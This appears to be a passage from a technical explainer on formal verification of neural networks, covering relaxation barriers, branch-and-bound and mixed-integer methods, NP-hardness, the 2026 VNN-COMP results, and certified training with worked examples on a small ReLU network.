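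In another experiment, Salman and colleagues looked for the largest radius they could prove safe around ten images from each of two datasets. For digit networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest perturbation PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times this radius. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the factor was 1.5 to 2. This experiment gives weaker evidence because the sample is small and some of the gap may come from PGD missing closer counterexamples.

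The networks were small by later standards, but faster computers would not remove the barrier, because the researchers had already solved the relaxed problems exactly. Getting a tighter bound requires using a different relaxation or splitting the problem into cases.

### Tighter relaxations

One way past the barrier, developed in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), is to treat a neuron as a function of its individual inputs, not just of their sum. In the example, h₁ is either 0 or x₁ + x₂, and x₁ is at most 1, so h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂. Similarly, h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, although each constraint involves only one neuron. In the paper's experiments, a fast algorithm based on such constraints outperformed the strongest possible method within the barrier.

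Semidefinite relaxations also lie outside the framework that Salman and colleagues studied. They start from the fact that ReLU satisfies h² = hz exactly, since h is either 0 or equal to z. The solver replaces the products of variables with entries in a matrix that must be positive semidefinite, a condition that every matrix of real products satisfies. For the example, let d = h₁ − h₂. Adding the equations for the two neurons and rearranging gives:

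(y − x₁)² + (d − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2

It follows that y ≤ x₁ + √2 ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This argument uses only sums, products and squares, so it also holds for the semidefinite relaxation, which therefore proves y ≤ 2.5. But the matrix can be very large, because it has a row and a column for every input and every neuron. With 784 inputs and 1,000 neurons, it would have about 3.2 million entries. Salman and colleagues also saw no clear way to extend the method to other operations such as max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several values.

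Multi-neuron relaxations use linear constraints on several neurons at once, such as h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2. Computing them for every neuron in a large network takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them only for a small group of neurons and use ordinary single-neuron bounds for the rest. They pick the group using the scores that verifiers normally use to decide which neuron to split into cases, since these scores identify neurons whose relaxation is too loose. They added the method to the established verifier Marabou and tested it on local robustness properties of networks that read handwritten digits. It solved 49% more problems than the original version and took 17% less time.

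### The limits of joint relaxation

With enough computation, a multi-neuron relaxation gives exact bounds for any ReLU network with one hidden layer, such as the example network. This is because the output is a linear function of that layer's outputs, and a linear function has the same maximum over a set of points as over the smallest convex set that contains them.

This no longer works in deeper networks. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves this with a network whose first layer turns a number t between −1 and 1 into h₁ = ReLU(t + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(t). As t rises, the point (h₁, h₂) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then in another to (2, 1). The next layers compute 2|h₁ − 1| + 2|h₂ − 0.5|, which is at least 1 everywhere on this path.

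However, any convex set that contains (0, 0) and (2, 1) also contains their midpoint (1, 0.5), where the expression is 0. So a relaxation that encloses each layer's possible values in a convex set cannot prove a lower bound above 0, no matter how many neurons it handles together. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 makes the error at least 1,000.

Relaxing several layers together does not solve the problem in general. Mao and colleagues show that if a relaxation covers only a fixed fraction of the layers, however large, adding layers that copy their inputs can make its error arbitrarily large. Covering the whole network at once would be exact but as hard as the original problem. They call this limitation the universal convex barrier and extend the result to common smooth activation functions.

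Joint relaxations can still give exact bounds in cases where the triangle cannot. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that every convex piecewise-linear function of one input can be computed by some network for which the triangle gives exact bounds. With two inputs, no such network exists even for the function that returns the larger input. One way to compute that function is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). When both inputs are between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1, but the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5. Mao and colleagues obtain exactly 1 by adding the constraint ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which links the unstable neuron to a stable one that carries x₂. An earlier multi-neuron method also gives 1.5, because it groups only unstable neurons and this network has just one unstable neuron.

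Mao and colleagues also prove that every continuous piecewise-linear function can be represented by a ReLU network for which a joint layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. The proof doesn't give a practical method, because building the network requires the exact bounds that a verifier is meant to compute. But it suggests that developers could train networks to suit joint relaxations, as they already do for simpler ones.

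### Choosing a method

| Method | Range proved for y | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | For a quick first check, or if training has made the intervals tight |
| Zonotope | −1 to 3 | If a later calculation needs the whole set of possible outputs |
| CROWN or DeepPoly | −2 to 3 with slopes of 1 | If intervals fail and there are many properties to check |
| α-CROWN | 0 to 3 | If a fixed slope just misses the proof and a graphics processor is available |
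| Triangle linear programme | 0 to 3 | For small networks, or to find the limit of single-neuron bounds |
| Semidefinite | 0 to 2.41 or better | For small networks with strong interactions between neurons |
| Joint relaxation | 0 to 2 | If a few unstable neurons cause most of the error |

Verifiers often combine these methods. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, starts from α-CROWN bounds and tightens them with additional linear constraints. For smaller networks, it can pass the resulting bounds to a mixed-integer programming solver, which represents each unstable ReLU exactly, as a choice between on and off.

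## Exact verification by splitting into cases

A verifier can avoid the loose bounds at unstable neurons by splitting the region into cases. In each case, every unstable neuron is either on, with an output equal to its total, or off, with an output of 0. The network's output is then a linear function of the inputs. The conditions that define the case, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, are also linear, so a linear programme can find the exact maximum for that case. The largest of these maxima is the true maximum over the region.

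The number of cases can reach 2ⁿ for n unstable neurons. The example network has four. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, so it can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Exact verification is practical only when the verifier can rule out large groups of cases at once.

### The case tree of the example network

Branch and bound computes a bound first and splits only where the bound is too loose. For the whole square, the triangle relaxation gives y ≤ 3, which doesn't prove y ≤ 2.5, so the verifier splits on neuron 1.

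If neuron 1 is off, then h₁ = 0 and y = h₂, which is at most 2. That settles this half of the square without a decision about neuron 2. If neuron 1 is on, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂, and the upper line for neuron 2 gives:

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3

The bound is still 3, at the corner (1, 1), so the verifier splits on neuron 2 as well. With neuron 2 off, y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. With neuron 2 on, y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

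```
whole square: y ≤ 3
├── neuron 1 off: y ≤ 2 (proved)
└── neuron 1 on: y ≤ 3
    ├── neuron 2 off: y ≤ 2 (proved)
    └── neuron 2 on: y ≤ 2 (proved)
```

Three leaves are enough to prove the property, compared with four combinations if each were checked separately. The reduction can be greater in a larger network, where a leaf with k undecided neurons can replace up to 2ᵏ combinations.

The same tree can also refute y ≤ 1.9, which the bound of 3 left undecided. The last leaf contains no relaxation, so its linear programme returns a real counterexample, such as (1, 0).

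### Why the worst case is hard

No known method avoids the exponential number of cases for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that finding a counterexample is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe both the input region and the violation. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in that proof.

The proof translates a logic problem into a network. In the satisfiability problem 3SAT, a formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Nobody has found an algorithm that answers this in polynomial time for all formulas. In the translation, each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and the clause above becomes one neuron:

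ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) = ReLU(c − a − b)

For inputs of 0 and 1, this neuron outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Since the network also accepts values in between, each variable gets two more neurons, ReLU(½ − a) and ReLU(a − ½). Their sum is ½ if a is exactly 0 or 1 and smaller otherwise. The output y is the total of these sums minus the outputs of all the clause neurons. For n variables, y is at most n/2, and it equals n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. A formula with four variables and three clauses gives a network with 11 hidden neurons, whose output can reach 2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A verifier that was fast on all networks could therefore also quickly decide whether any such formula is satisfiable.

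The original proof used a different pair of neurons, which was meant to keep the inputs near 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange point out that this pair allows every value in between. If every input is ½, the three terms of any clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true and every formula comes out as satisfiable.

NP-completeness also requires a short certificate that a counterexample exists. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the certificate, but didn't show that it can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of on and off states, from which a linear programme can find the input in polynomial time. No short certificate of this kind is known for the absence of counterexamples, so a proof may need a very large tree.

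The problem is hard even for simple networks. The network above has only one hidden layer and one output, and Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard in deeper networks whose weights and biases take just three values: one negative, one positive and zero. But if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time however many inputs there are.

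NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a network trained to avoid collisions may be easier to verify than one built to encode a hard formula. Katz and colleagues proved the first of their ten ACAS Xu properties on 41 networks with about 1.5 million splits. That is about 37,000 per network, a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰, but the proofs still took almost 110 hours in total. We can't tell from the theorem how large a particular trained network can be before it becomes too hard to verify.

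### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer programme is a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. To encode an unstable neuron with total z between l and u, Sälzer and Lange write out the following constraints, with h as the neuron's output, s as an auxiliary variable and d as the on-off choice:

z = h − s

h ≥ 0, s ≥ 0

h ≤ u(1 − d)

s ≤ −l·d

d is 0 or 1

If d = 0, then s must be 0 and h = z, so the neuron is on. If d = 1, then h must be 0 and the neuron is off. A general-purpose solver such as Gurobi can use these constraints for all neurons to determine exactly whether the property holds.

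The solver uses branch and bound. It first lets each d take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating d from the constraints then gives h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper side of the triangle, so the solver also starts from a bound of 3 for the example network. The encoding remains exact if the range from l to u is wider than necessary, but the search starts from a worse bound. With l = −100 and u = 100 for both neurons, the first bound would be 101, so verifiers spend time tightening the range of every neuron before they call the solver. If the property leaves an input unbounded, suitable values of l and u may not exist.

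Solving time depends heavily on the number of unstable neurons, because each one adds a binary variable. Li and colleagues ran a mixed-integer solver on 100 problems about CIFAR-10 photographs. Its running time rose almost exponentially with the number of binary variables, from milliseconds to hundreds of seconds, and many runs hit the 2,500-second limit.

### Satisfiability solving and learning from conflicts

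Reluplex postpones splitting for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programmes that starts from trial values and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Each neuron has two variables, its total z and its output h, and Reluplex lets them temporarily violate the constraint h = max(0, z).

To look for an input that gives y ≥ 2.5 in the example network, Reluplex could begin by setting h₁ to 2.5 and every other hidden and input variable to 0. This satisfies the output condition but not the first ReLU, because z₁ is still 0. Raising z₁ to 2.5 repairs the ReLU but violates another constraint, because x₁ + x₂ can't exceed 2. No series of repairs can succeed, because no such input exists. In the experiments, Reluplex split on a neuron only after repairing it five times.

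Reluplex also recalculates variable ranges during the search, which often shows that a neuron is stable in the current case. Katz and colleagues report that splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled all the others. They compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. Gurobi solved three in about a second each but timed out whenever it had to split into cases. Of the four general logic solvers, two solved two queries each and the other two solved none.

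Some of these ideas, including conflict analysis, come from satisfiability solvers. If the eighth nested split leads to a contradiction, the cause may be the fifth. Reluplex can then undo splits eight, seven and six together instead of trying their alternatives one by one.

Its successor Marabou and the newer verifier NeuralSAT belong to a family of tools that, according to Li and colleagues, represent neuron states as logical variables and learn new clauses during the search. Suppose such a tool has fixed both neurons of the example network as off. The output is then 0, which contradicts y > 2.5. Neuron 1 being off is enough to cause a contradiction, because neuron 2 can contribute at most 2. The tool can therefore record the clause "neuron 1 is on" and skip the case where neuron 1 is off and neuron 2 is on. In a large tree, a clause learned in one branch can remove cases from many others.

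### Star sets

Another approach carries the whole set of possible values forward through the network. A star set consists of a centre c, a list of direction vectors v₁ to vₖ, and linear constraints on how far a point may lie along each direction:

{c + a₁v₁ + … + aₖvₖ, where the coefficients a satisfy the constraints}

Multiplying a star by a layer's weights changes only its centre and directions, so this step is exact. At an unstable neuron, the verifier splits the star in two by adding a constraint that the neuron's total is at least 0 in one part and at most 0 in the other. It then sets that neuron's coordinate to 0 in the second part.

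For the example network, this produces four stars. The output is always 0 in the star where both neurons are off, and it ranges from 0 to 2 in each of the other three. The exact set of outputs is therefore 0 to 2. An engineer can check this set against any number of output requirements without repeating the analysis, or pass it to a model of the system that the network controls.

The number of stars can double at every unstable neuron. To limit this growth, a tool can enclose the ReLU in its triangle relaxation and keep a single, larger star. If that star overlaps the unsafe outputs, the tool refines it. The verifiers NNV and nnenum use star sets.

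### Branch and bound with fast bounds

Solving a linear programme for every case is slow, so α,β-CROWN computes the bounds by backward propagation on a graphics processor. The propagation has to use the constraint that each split adds. In the example, once neuron 1 is on, y is at least x₁ + x₂. Over the whole square, x₁ + x₂ can be as low as −2, but this case contains only inputs with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.

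The β-CROWN method subtracts β(x₁ + x₂) from the expression, for some β ≥ 0. Since x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 in this case, the subtraction never raises the value, so any lower bound on the result is also a lower bound on y. With β = 1 the result is 0, which proves y ≥ 0. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune β and the slopes α together by gradient ascent.

Ladner and colleagues list two further methods in α,β-CROWN that add cutting planes: GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. A cutting plane is a linear constraint that excludes part of the relaxation but no real counterexample. BICCOS derives such constraints from cases it has already proved. Let dᵢ be 1 if neuron i is off and 0 if it is on. If no counterexample has neurons 1, 2 and 3 all off, then every counterexample satisfies d₁ + d₂ + d₃ ≤ 2. This constraint is the linear form of a learned clause, and the verifier can use it in the rest of the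 tree.

In 2025, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, added domain clipping, which makes use of bounds that earlier versions threw away. For the example network, the failed first attempt produced the inequality y ≤ x₁ + 2. A counterexample to y ≤ 2.5 must therefore have x₁ > 0.5, and the verifier can discard the rest of the square. In the remaining strip, both totals lie between −0.5 and 2, so the upper line for each neuron becomes 0.8z + 0.4. Adding the two gives:

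y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

This proves the property without a single split.

Shrinking the box in this way is "relaxed clipping", and a simple formula does it for each input. "Complete clipping" instead tightens the range of selected neurons directly. It finds the lowest value of a·x + c over a box with centre x̂ and half-widths εⱼ, subject to a linear constraint g·x + k ≤ 0, by maximising an expression with one unknown, β ≥ 0:

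(a + βg)·x̂ − Σⱼ |aⱼ + βgⱼ|εⱼ + c + βk

Zhou and colleagues report that this is about 880 times as fast as solving the same problem with Gurobi, at comparable accuracy. Clipping reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96% on one set of control problems. On another, which involves balancing a pole on a cart, complete clipping cut the time from 1,602 to 142 seconds. A harder quadrotor task timed out without clipping and finished in 78,818 seconds (about 22 hours) with it. The extra precision doesn't always save time, though. On one benchmark, complete clipping took 2,846 seconds, compared with 1,581 without any clipping.

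### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

A verifier can also split the input region into smaller boxes. Dividing the example square at x₁ = 0 gives upper bounds on y of 1.33 on the left and 2.67 on the right. Dividing the right half again at x₁ = 0.5 gives 1.8 and 2.4, so three boxes are enough to prove y ≤ 2.5.

Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. Each split narrows the ranges of many neurons at once, and the pieces remain boxes, for which bounds are easy to compute. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs produces 32 boxes. Halving the range of every pixel in a digit image produces far too many boxes, and halving only a few of the ranges usually changes the bounds very little. Verifiers therefore split on neurons for images, since good bounds can leave far fewer unstable neurons than there are pixels.

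Neuron splitting also has an advantage when the margin is small. The case tree above proves y ≤ 2 exactly, but splitting the input into finitely many boxes cannot prove it with triangle bounds. Any box with a corner at (1, 1) contains inputs with x₁ > x₂ and inputs with x₁ < x₂, so neuron 2 stays unstable. At that corner, neuron 1 contributes 2 and neuron 2's upper line is slightly above 0, so the bound on y exceeds 2.

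### Choosing which neuron to split

A poor choice of split near the top of the tree can make the verifier repeat the same work in every branch below. BaBSR, a common rule for choosing splits, quickly estimates how much each one would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes BaBSR's best candidates, tries each split and computes the new bounds before choosing one.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, extend the trial to two levels of splits, but only near the top of the tree. In Marabou, they score a trial split by how many other neurons it stabilises. If it stabilises *a* neurons in one branch and *b* in the other, the score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). Stabilising nine and one gives 0.8, while five and five gives 2.3, so the rule favours balanced splits. A neuron that is on in both branches of a trial split is on throughout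 the current case, so the trials can also stabilise neurons directly.

The benefit of lookahead depends on the verifier. With BaBSR as its usual rule, Marabou solved 47 of 235 problems in one benchmark with lookahead and 30 without it. On four digit-recognition networks, with 500 problems each, the change ranged from one fewer problem solved to nine more. α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, solved only two additional problems with lookahead across six image networks, but its average time on problems that needed splitting fell by 15% to 24%. Trial splits waste time on easy problems. Lookahead increased Marabou's time on one easy problem from 0.22 seconds to 2.48, but reduced its time on a hard one from 538 seconds to 66.

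### Searching for a counterexample first

If a property is false, a verifier that only splits and bounds may work through much of the tree of cases before it reaches one that contains a counterexample. An attack such as PGD may find a counterexample almost immediately. In experiments by Li and colleagues, PGD took an average of 0.002 seconds per photograph.

According to Davis and colleagues, α,β-CROWN first runs an attack, then tries to prove the property with bounds alone, and starts splitting only if both fail. In their tests with lookahead, it solved 619 problems on the six image networks, and 206 of these, about a third, needed no splitting.

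Attacks can also miss counterexamples, and the verifier then keeps splitting a region that it can never prove safe. E-Globe, by Li and colleagues, uses a search that reduces this risk. The search keeps h and s from the mixed-integer encoding but replaces the binary variable with the condition h·s = 0, which forces at least one of them to be 0. An optimiser for smooth problems can handle this condition to within a very small tolerance, but it may stop at a local optimum.

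For a classifier, E-Globe looks for the smallest margin between the scores of the right class and another class. On CIFAR-10 photographs with a radius of 0.03, the margin it found was on average 0.003 above the true minimum, while PGD's was 0.204 above it. The search takes up to about 30 seconds, much longer than PGD, so it makes sense to run PGD first.

E-Globe then combines this upper bound on the smallest margin with a lower bound from β-CROWN and splits until the two are within a chosen tolerance. If the lower bound is still negative and the upper bound positive at that point, the property remains undecided, so Li and colleagues class the method as incomplete. E-Globe chooses the next split using the on-off pattern at the best input found so far. This raised the lower bound faster than FSB did, but Li and colleagues tested it on only one problem.

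### Changes to a few pixels

All the properties so far let every input change a little. An attacker might instead change a few pixels by any amount. A 784-pixel digit image has about 2.4 × 10¹² possible sets of five pixels, and checking each set separately would take far too long.

A verifier can still bound a linear function over all these choices at once by calculating the largest increase each pixel could cause and adding up the five largest. This bound is often too loose to prove the property, so *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem into cases by where the changed pixels are.

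Each case in the tree specifies a set of pixels and a minimum number of changes that must fall inside it, assuming the attacker uses the whole budget. Suppose at least two changes fall among pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8. Each of the six possible pairs is contained in at least one of the sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, so the verifier can replace the case with three new ones instead of six. Once a case identifies specific changed pixels, the verifier can split it by adding another changed pixel, with one new case for each possible choice. If all five changed pixels are known and the bound is still too loose, the verifier passes the case to a mixed-integer solver.

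Before each run, FocusBranch samples cases of different sizes, estimates how often their bounds succeed and how long they take, and chooses a starting point. Deng and colleagues tested it on 11 networks that classify digits or small pictures of clothing, excluding images they already knew how to attack successfully within the five-pixel limit. With 30 minutes per problem, it proved 641 of the remaining 740, while the best earlier tool proved 375.

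Some of the improvement comes from processing many cases together on a graphics processor, which the earlier tool couldn't do, and some comes from the new way of splitting. On one network, FocusBranch proved 61 of 70 problems with both kinds of split, but 49 when Deng and colleagues disabled one kind and 56 when they disabled the other. Each additional pixel makes the problem much harder. Across the same 11 networks, FocusBranch proved 87% of problems with five changed pixels but 57% with six.

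## How large a network can be verified, and training for it

Each additional unstable neuron can double the number of cases an exact proof needs, so the largest network a verifier can handle depends on the property as well as the network. Researchers therefore measure progress by running verifiers on shared sets of problems. The main such test is VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020.

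### The 2026 competition

Eleven teams entered thirteen verifiers in the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the neural network verification competition. Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all verifiers on rented computers of equal cost, and ten of the thirteen in 2026 used one with a graphics processor.

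A set of problems enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. In 2026 this track had 24 sets with 3,373 problems, and another six sets formed an extended track. One table by Ladner and colleagues lists seven of the 24 sets as extended, but their detailed results agree with the total of 3,373. These are the results of the top four verifiers and of SuperSimple, which came ninth:

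| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total solved | Share of 3,373 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 93.8% | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 92.1% | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 79.4% | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 78.2% | 1,725.5 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 46.0% | 665.3 |

On each set, the verifier with the most points scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so the maximum total score is 2,400. Every set has equal weight, whether it has 12 problems or 1,080.

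Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote SuperSimple as a baseline. It runs a PGD attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and stops if these fail, without splitting the problem into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods help mainly in proving true properties. Part of the gap may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

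Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines known techniques, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and tuned ReLU slopes, with its own branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. Vibecheck tied with α,β-CROWN on 13 of the 24 sets and beat it on two, and the organisers penalised none of its answers. More than half of its deficit came from one set about traffic signs, in which no verifier proved any property and Vibecheck found 22 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 36.

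### How the choice of problems affects the totals

The 1,080 safeNLP problems, which are about text classifiers, make up almost a third of the regular track. They are easy for the best tools, and α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all of them. SuperSimple solved 823, which was more than half of all the problems it solved. On the rest of the track, α,β-CROWN solved 91% and SuperSimple 32%.

Other sets leave out the easy cases. The α,β-CROWN team contributed 400 problems on images from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, after removing every image for which plain CROWN bounds were enough. SuperSimple, which relies on such bounds, found counterexamples for 68 of these problems but proved no properties. A verifier's score on a filtered set therefore doesn't estimate how often it would succeed on a randomly chosen image.

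This effect was large in another set, Challenging Certified Training. Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It settled 95% of the 60,000 cases. He then chose ten images per network, including three that had taken more than 100 seconds and three that had timed out. In the competition, with about six minutes per problem, α,β-CROWN settled 63% of these 60 cases.

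Developers can also tune their tools to the competition's problem sets, which most users can't do for their own networks. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested eight verifiers from the 2021 and 2022 generation with their default settings on 79 networks that classify digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, using 100 images per network and a radius of 0.012. Of the 2,500 problems on ReLU networks for digits, 2,308 were solved by at least one of the three verifiers that use graphics processors, but only 948 were solved by all three.

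The best tool also depended on the activation function. For digit-recognition networks with tanh, a smooth activation function, VeriNet solved 556 of 600 problems on an ordinary processor, while two tools that ran on graphics processors solved 319 between them. An engineer with an unusual network should therefore try several verifiers, including ones that rank lower overall.

### Why parameter count misleads

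A network's parameters are its weights and biases. In the 2026 competition, their number was a poor guide to difficulty, as these results for α,β-CROWN show:

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| cGAN | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
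| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |

VGG16 recognises objects in photographs and is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 properties allow only one pixel to change. Each neuron in its first layer takes input from a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, so changing one pixel can affect the neurons at no more than nine of about 50,000 positions. The rest of that layer stays constant, and many later neurons change too little to become unstable. Other VGG16 properties allow every pixel to vary, so the perfect score covers very different problems. The VGG16 problems also had longer time limits, averaging 20 minutes each, while the vision transformer problems had 100 seconds each.

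The difficulty of verification depends mainly on the number of unstable neurons, the number of inputs, the perturbation radius and the margin by which the property holds. Changing the last two can make the example network harder to verify, even though it still has only six weights. Suppose the inputs lie within ε of (0.5, 0) in the L∞ norm. With ε = 0.25, both neurons' totals lie between 0 and 1, so both neurons are stable and the triangle relaxation gives the exact maximum, 1.5. With ε = 0.5, the totals lie between −0.5 and 1.5, so both neurons are unstable, and the relaxation gives y ≤ 2.25 although the true maximum is 2. This bound still proves y ≤ 2.5, but it can't prove y ≤ 2.1, where the margin is smaller, so the verifier has to split.

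Input splitting works well when there are few inputs, even if the network has millions of weights. Each lattice network takes only two inputs, and five verifiers solved all 32 problems.

It is even possible to make a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. ReLUSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, does this by replacing stable neurons with unstable ones. For instance, suppose a neuron's total z always lies between 1 and 3, so that its output is simply z. The same output can come from two neurons:

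z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

The totals of both new neurons range from −1 to 1. When z is 2, the original neuron outputs exactly 2, but the triangle relaxation of the new pair allows anything from 1.5 to 2.5. The competition included 120 problems based on this method, some with the original networks and some with the altered ones. α,β-CROWN solved all 120, while SuperSimple solved 52.

### Transformers and language models

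A transformer is a network built around attention, a step that calculates from the input how strongly each part of it should influence the others. A vision transformer applies attention to patches of an image. Attention is hard to verify because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, and because it uses softmax, a smooth function that turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1.

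Branch and bound works much better on ReLU networks than on attention because a split at a ReLU neuron completely removes the error in that neuron's convex enclosure. Attention multiplies variables together, and a split only reduces the error for a product. For example, suppose a and b each lie between −1 and 1. When both are 0, their product is 0, but the tightest convex enclosure allows any value from −1 to 1. Splitting the range of a at 0 halves the largest error.

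The α,β-CROWN team made the competition's two vision transformers especially small, with two and three layers, and replaced layer normalisation, a standard operation, with a simpler one. The networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The properties to be verified allow each colour value to change by up to 1/255. The team removed images that were easy to prove robust using CROWN-like bounds, and images for which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample.

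Of the remaining 200 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck proved 111. A third tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but nobody has confirmed this result. Other tools could have refuted a false claim by producing a counterexample, but the filtering had removed most images with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

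In safeNLP, the competition's main problem set about language, the verifiers analyse only a classifier with 128 hidden neurons and about 4,000 parameters. The language model, Sentence-BERT, converts the sentences into numbers and is not verified. One version of the classifier recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and another recognises medical questions. The best verifiers proved 418 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662.

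Some researchers are now working on verifying larger language models. *ZonoGPT* (2026), by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, two of whom develop NeuralSAT, is subtitled as a step "towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models". An abstract domain is a family of enclosing sets, such as intervals or zonotopes. No problem in the 2026 competition involves a proof about a complete language model, and everyday language models have billions of parameters. For large image classifiers, researchers often use randomized smoothing instead of formal proof, which gives a statistical guarantee.

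### Training on interval bounds

Developers can also make verification easier by training the network for it. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. For a classifier, the usual loss on one image is:

L = log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−mᵢ))

Here mᵢ is the score of the right class minus the score of wrong class i, and the sum covers all wrong classes. The loss is close to 0 if every margin mᵢ is large. To make a network robust, developers want to lower the highest loss that any input within the radius can cause. Finding that highest loss exactly is as hard as verification, so they work with estimates.

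Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD on each training image and uses the loss on the altered image it finds. Because this is the loss at an actual input, it cannot exceed the worst-case loss. Interval training instead uses an upper bound on the worst-case loss. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) defines this interval-bound loss, L_IBP, by replacing each margin mᵢ with the lowest value that interval propagation allows. If all these values are positive, the intervals prove robustness.

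The example network has one requirement, y ≤ 2.5, so its margin is m = 2.5 − y. The true maximum of y over the square is 2, which gives a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47. Interval propagation proves only that y ≤ 4, so the margin falls to −1.5 and the loss rises to 1.70. Training on this loss penalises the weights on x₂, because they widen the intervals even where their effects cancel in the output.

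Suppose training shrinks those two weights from 1 and −1 to 0.2 and −0.2. Each neuron's total then lies between −1.2 and 1.2, and one pass of interval arithmetic proves y ≤ 2.4. But the output at (0, 0.5) also falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the alarm that should sound at 0.2 no longer goes off. Interval training can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs in the same way.

Interval bounds are so loose at the start of training that using the full radius makes training unstable. The original method starts with a tiny radius and increases it over hundreds of passes through the data. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes later improvements that shorten this phase, including better starting weights and an added penalty term.

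Training on tighter bounds such as CROWN's usually gives worse results than training on looser interval bounds. According to research that Melis and colleagues cite, tighter relaxations make the loss less continuous and harder to minimise. Interval training also pushes the network towards weights that make the intervals tight, which training on other relaxations doesn't do.

### Mixed losses

Pure interval training sacrifices more accuracy than necessary, because branch and bound can prove properties that intervals alone can't. Most recent methods therefore combine the interval loss with adversarial training. The simplest combination is MTL-IBP:

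L_MTL-IBP = (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_IBP

L_adv is the loss on an image found by an attack, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that the developer chooses. This α is unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. For the example network with α = 0.05, the loss is 0.95 × 0.47 + 0.05 × 1.70, or about 0.54.

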